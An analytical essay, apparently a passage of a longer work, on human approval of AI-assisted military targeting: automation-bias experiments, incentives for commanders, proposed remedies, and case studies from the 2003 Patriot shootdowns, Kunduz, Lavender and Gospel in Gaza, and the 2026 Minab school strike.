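Approvers may also think about how others will judge them. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), fifty participants read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to a harmful outcome. They blamed the AI more than the user and rated it better able to foresee the harm, by an average of 67.9 to 38.1. But the AI may have seemed closer to the harm or seemed to break a moral rule, and either could explain the result. The result may not apply to decision aids, because a human acts last when using one.

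Research on partly automated cars points the other way. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated system both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. The apartment house case is similar because the analyst failed to catch the aid's error. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), whether people thought it made sense to blame software at all was the most important factor in how much they blamed an AI system. A commander therefore can't count on people to blame the aid instead of the humans involved.

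In a 2021 study of medical liability, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. The doctor gained no comparable protection by rejecting a recommendation for unusual care. A military board of inquiry may reason differently from these mock jurors, but if it reasons similarly, an officer who follows the AI's recommendation will be better protected from blame than one who overrides it.

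People may bring in an AI to feel less responsible. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved the AI gave away significantly less. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. The stakes were small, and participants gained personally from being selfish, whereas a commander usually doesn't gain personally from approving a strike.

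### When refusing costs more

Penalties can make approval the safer choice for an officer's career even when it is the worse choice for the residents. Suppose that a commander who has seen the imagery thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the building is a home. A wrongful strike would cost the commander ten points of career damage, and refusing to strike a real command post would cost two. The expected penalties are:

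Approve: 0.3 × 10 = 3

Refuse: 0.7 × 2 = 1.4

This commander refuses. Now suppose that investigators discover only one wrongful strike in five, because hardly anyone inspects the rubble, while a command post left standing is always discovered because it keeps directing fire. The expected penalty for approving falls to 0.6, and the commander approves.

Refusal becomes the safer choice for the commander once the chance that the building is a home exceeds about 17 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. If agreeing with the aid also halves the penalty for a wrongful strike, the second figure rises to about 67 percent. The commander would then have a personal reason to approve strikes on some buildings that were more likely than not to be homes.

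The numbers are invented, but a headquarters' rules can change the real ones. If staff have to justify each refusal in writing but can approve with a click, refusing takes more effort. Simpson's proposed duty to follow a proven aid would also discourage refusal, unless it protected officers who had a good reason to disagree. Inspecting more strike sites would encourage refusal. Simply increasing the punishment for wrongful strikes could lead to the excessive caution that Chomanski feared.

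### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Holding people accountable for their accuracy seems to reduce automation bias. In a 2000 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less of it among participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports holding commanders responsible, provided they are judged on whether the targets were real and not on how many they struck.

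The evidence for training is mixed. Skitka and colleagues also taught participants about automation bias, after which they followed fewer wrong instructions from the software but were no better at noticing problems it had failed to report. Similar training for a targeting staff might reduce strikes on falsely nominated buildings without helping anyone find the command posts the software had missed. CSET sensibly recommends examinations and formal qualifications for operators of lethal systems, but it offers no trial showing how many errors qualified operators would catch.

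Adding a second person helps less than one might expect. In the same training experiment, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow the software when other information contradicted it. Both crew members had the same displays. To do better, a second analyst would probably need separate evidence, like the intercepted calls in the earlier calculation.

Many designers propose that users commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other designs in 2021 with 199 online volunteers, who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Together, these groups relied less on wrong advice than people who received the advice with an explanation straight away, but participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Deciding first does not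 always keep people from deferring to wrong advice, since everyone in the aircraft experiments gave an initial answer and some still abandoned a correct one.

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation can also make people less willing to change their minds. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. A targeting staff that recorded its judgments first might strike fewer homes that the AI had mistaken for command posts, but also reject more command posts that the AI had identified correctly.

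Having the analyst judge before seeing the aid's output is difficult when the aid searches a whole city, because any building on the list is there because the aid nominated it. A headquarters could mix the nominated buildings with others and hide the scores until the analyst had classified each one. This would take more work, perhaps twice as much if half the buildings were not nominated by the aid, and would be impractical when the enemy staff is about to leave.

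Slower approval should help when someone can use the extra time to check something. The luggage and vehicle experiments suggest that a few more seconds can improve decisions, but they offer little evidence on whether an hour is better than ten minutes. An analyst who spends the hour looking at the same ambiguous photograph may only become more confident. Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checkpoints when the stakes pass set thresholds, and decision logs that others can audit. Nobody appears to have tested their scheme, though auditors could at least use the logs to see whether anyone ever refuses at a checkpoint.

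A better aid may make its users worse at catching the errors that remain. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported more automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. A headquarters could plant false target nominations, with a safeguard to stop any strike on them. If analysts forwarded 40 of 100 planted errors, the commander should stop treating their approval as a reliable check until someone found out why.

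## Who approved and who answered in real strikes

Armed forces do not publish how many planted errors their analysts catch, so outsiders have to judge human approval mainly from strikes that went wrong. On paper, a person with authority approved almost all of those strikes, but what that person could check and the consequences that followed varied much more.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment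 had failed. The battery's crew also had no direct link to battalion headquarters because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The crew formally made the decision, but they had almost nothing to check the classification against. The British investigators also criticised choices that others had made long before. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, though they could have been limited to the types Iraq might use. Training had taught crews to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

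Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre writes in his book *Army of None* that units were keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution, and that an officer responded to the false report by ordering a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The battery was in auto-fire mode, so it fired without anyone ordering it to.

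The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units created potentially millions of encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. Even a very rare fault was therefore likely to kill someone. There appears to be no public record that the Army punished anyone for either shootdown.

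### Kunduz

Similar mistakes happen without AI. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship was supposed to hit a building that the Taliban had seized in Kunduz, Afghanistan. It fired instead on a trauma centre a few hundred metres away, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, published a redacted version of its investigation. The gunship had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and an equipment failure kept the crew from receiving the list in flight. After the crew moved away to avoid a suspected missile, the coordinates they had entered led their sensors to an open field. They looked for a building that matched the description they had heard over the radio and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original path, its targeting system pointed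 to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the hospital.

The crew would have spared the hospital if they had trusted the machine. The American ground commander who approved the attack could not see the hospital. Staff at a headquarters in Bagram had the hospital's coordinates on their list of protected sites. The crew radioed the coordinates of their target about a minute before firing, but nobody at the headquarters realized in time that they were the hospital's.

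Central Command disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced a criminal charge. The command accepted that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but said this was not a war crime because they had not known they were attacking a hospital. The families received $6,000 for each person killed.

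### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They said that early in the war Lavender, which scores individuals, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent of them correct. Commanders then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

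One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. Checking that a target was male would catch very few of those errors, since most of the people listed by mistake were also men.

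The officers also said that the permitted number of civilian deaths rose with the target's rank, from 15 or 20 for a junior militant to, in several cases, more than 100 for a senior commander. In Abraham's earlier reporting, former officers made similar criticisms of Gospel, which recommends buildings to strike. They said that it produced targets far faster than people could, and that target files stated how many civilians an attack was likely to kill.

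The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

Later reporting supported the claims about casualty limits. In December 2024 the *New York Times* described an order from 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on ordinary fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians each. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after Hamas's attack that day but said its methods remained lawful. The order does not show how long officers spent on each name or how often Lavender was wrong.

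If the officers' account is right, the sample check resembled what supporters of certification propose. Somebody measured an error rate, and senior people accepted it in advance. But they cut back the individual checks because of that rate, and those checks were the main protection for people the software had marked by mistake.

No public record shows that Israel has disciplined anyone for relying on either system. It has sometimes punished officers quickly for other strikes. After its forces killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, the military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders within a week. Action on Armed Violence, a British monitoring group, examined 52 Israeli inquiries into alleged abuses up to mid-2025. Only one had led to a prison sentence, for abusing detainees.

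### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

Sources differ on how many people died. Iranian authorities told the *New York Times* that at least 175 had died, a figure Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeats, while Iranian state media reported 168. Just Security counted at least 165. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156, including 120 children. That matches the figures of a UN fact-finding mission, which attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day, 22 of them at a sports complex in the town of Lamerd and at least 156 in this strike. *UN-backed experts cite possible US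 war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report carried by Gulf News, says there has been no final count.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in June, "I don't think it was us". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

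### The first explanation: an old database entry

According to press reports, a preliminary US inquiry had found by 11 March that American forces hit the school by mistake. Human Rights Watch cites a *New York Times* report that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. But a *Washington Post* analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. NPR's analysis, carried by Michigan Public (2026), dated the wall to between 2013 and 2016.

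Officials told the *Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. On this account, the intelligence agency had failed to update a record, and the missiles hit a building that the record listed as military.

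Stale data like this can cause even a well-tested aid to fail. A date next to the entry might have given an officer a reason to ask for a new picture.

### What Bloomberg reported in September

On 20 September Bloomberg published a longer account, citing officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. The review blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and too much trust in AI, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *в США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026). O'Connor lists similar causes and adds that people ignored warnings.

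*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's article in a newsletter hostile to the administration. It reports that a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder likewise reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. So someone in the US government knew what the building was, but the information did not reach the people choosing targets seven years later.

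US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Erfan, Maven helped staff build and check target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some Central Command personnel expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag the school. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

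The March and September accounts are compatible. Some people failed to keep the database current, and others relied on software to catch the errors. If the staff thought Maven was checking the intelligence and Palantir thought the military was, nobody was checking it. This is a more ordinary failure than the responsibility gap philosophers describe, because the Pentagon could have given someone that job before the war.

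Maven's exact role is uncertain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own. Both could be true if Maven drew the site from an existing list of military buildings and moved it up the queue for human approval.

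The few public figures on Maven's accuracy do not resolve this. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its score fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are for an old version of the software, and they measure how well it recognised objects in images. A model that recognised every truck could still put forward a school as a target if the school was listed as a barracks.

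### Who approved it, and what they could check

No public account identifies the officer who approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was giving his opinion, not describing the inquiry's findings.

According to Semafor, people would normally have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for a computer vision check, which compares satellite images taken at different times to find changes. This might well have found the wall. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a check, and reviewers who saw only the old information had little reason to. The staff may therefore have relied too much on one kind of software and failed to use another that could have saved the school.

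The number of targets also limited what anyone could check. Suppose that 20 reviewers divided 1,000 targets between them and each worked for 12 hours:

20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes per target

The figure of 20 reviewers is hypothetical, and some targets had probably been on file for years. But 14 minutes would be enough to compare two satellite images or search for the school's website. The time reviewers actually had depended on how many people the command assigned and how many targets its leaders wanted to hit on the first day.

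Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have asked the right question, but the Pentagon had removed most of them. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). The Intercept (2026) reported that the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Erfan, citing Bloomberg, says no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

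The cuts to the civilian protection programme are the clearest known case in the Minab record of a senior leader accepting a risk. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, report that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asked top commanders in 2025 whether to cut the programme. All of them said to keep it, and he cut it anyway. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. The commanders were more cautious than Hegseth about cutting the programme, although supporters of a more senior authority expect distance from the battle to make leaders more cautious.

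Even the full team might not have saved the school. Ten specialists sharing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, and they might have started with the sites already marked as risky. The database listed the school as a military building, so it might have been low on their list.

### Who has answered for Minab

More than nine months after the strike, there is no public report that the United States has disciplined anyone. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to O'Connor. After the Kunduz strike, Central Command took just under seven months to publish its investigation and announce the penalties.

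The military seems to have learned early that it was responsible for the strike. Cohen reported for CNN in July that the first two stages of a standard damage assessment had pointed to the United States within a week. Leaders then delayed ordering the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a separate inquiry that began in March interviewed service members involved in the strike.

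Congress has pressed for the results of the Pentagon's investigation without success. In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted it (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July, more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version within a week, and a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. In October, Bloomberg reported that the report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The report still had not appeared after the elections.

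The UN mission published its own conclusions in September. It found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. The people who aimed the missile may still not have known that the building was a school. The mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly and that its failure to identify the school was "beyond mere negligence", as quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. It therefore saw reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

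The finding depends on the disputed view that recklessness is enough for such a crime. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the report is not binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it. In March, Human Rights Watch had made the more modest argument that the military broke the law of war by failing to take all feasible precautions, and had called for the United States to discipline or prosecute those responsible.

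The military has changed Maven more visibly than it has held anyone to account. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. But it cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a school listed as a barracks, someone still has to change the entry, or the next staff to use the database may rely on the same error. In August, the Pentagon was also considering partly restoring the civilian harm programme, Rose and Allam reported.

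### The record of discipline

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people, is the closest precedent for Minab. The CIA had proposed a Yugoslav arms agency as a target but gave the wrong address for it. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old location, three years after it moved. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. So the United States has punished people who supplied a false target, not only those who fired.

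Criminal proceedings are rarer. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, mistook a Canadian training exercise in Afghanistan for an attack and killed four soldiers. The Air Force charged him with manslaughter, then dropped that charge. A general later found him guilty of dereliction of duty in a disciplinary hearing, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700.

| Strike | Where the mistake began | Publicly known punishment |
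|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A US warship's crew misread its radar data | None |
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | Wrong address and outdated databases | One dismissal, six reprimands |
| Canadian troops, Afghanistan, 2002 | A pilot mistook training for an attack | Pilot fined and reprimanded |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Software misclassified the aircraft | None |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Software reported a false missile | None |
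| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | A crew misidentified the building | 16 people disciplined |
| Family in Kabul, 2021 | Analysts misread surveillance video | None |
| Minab school, 2026 | Outdated database, according to press reports | None so far |

It is tempting to conclude that automation protects people from punishment. Three of the five strikes without AI or automatic classification led to discipline, compared with none of the three in which such software played a part. But if punishment had nothing to do with software, all three punished strikes would still fall in the group of five fairly often:

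(5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (8 × 7 × 6) ≈ 18 percent

The Minab inquiry could still lead to penalties, and a single one would change the comparison. The eight cases also became famous because of who died, so they are not a random sample. The *New York Times* reporter Azmat Khan obtained 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian harm from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Most of those strikes never became international news, and none of the assessments recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

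### What the cases cannot settle

Nobody outside the armed forces can tell from these cases whether AI makes wrongful strikes more or less common. Minab is one known mistake among more than 1,000 targets on the first day, which gives a minimum error rate of roughly 0.1 percent. Investigators examined the school because more than a hundred children died there, and smaller mistakes may have gone unrecorded. No comparable figure exists for a campaign of the same size without Maven, and commanders might never have attempted 1,000 strikes in a day without it.

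The information needed to do better may be getting scarcer. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had scrapped a database of civilian harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the department acknowledged in August that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025. About as many died in the one school. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the result afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

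The cases give firmer evidence that formal approval can mean very little. An officer in 2003 set off a launch without ordering one, and the ground commander at Kunduz approved an attack on a building he could not see. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made the same point about AI at a congressional hearing in September. Nobody can yet say how well it applies to Minab, but the Pentagon's unpublished report may show who approved the target, how long they had, and whether their screen gave any sign that the information was a decade old.
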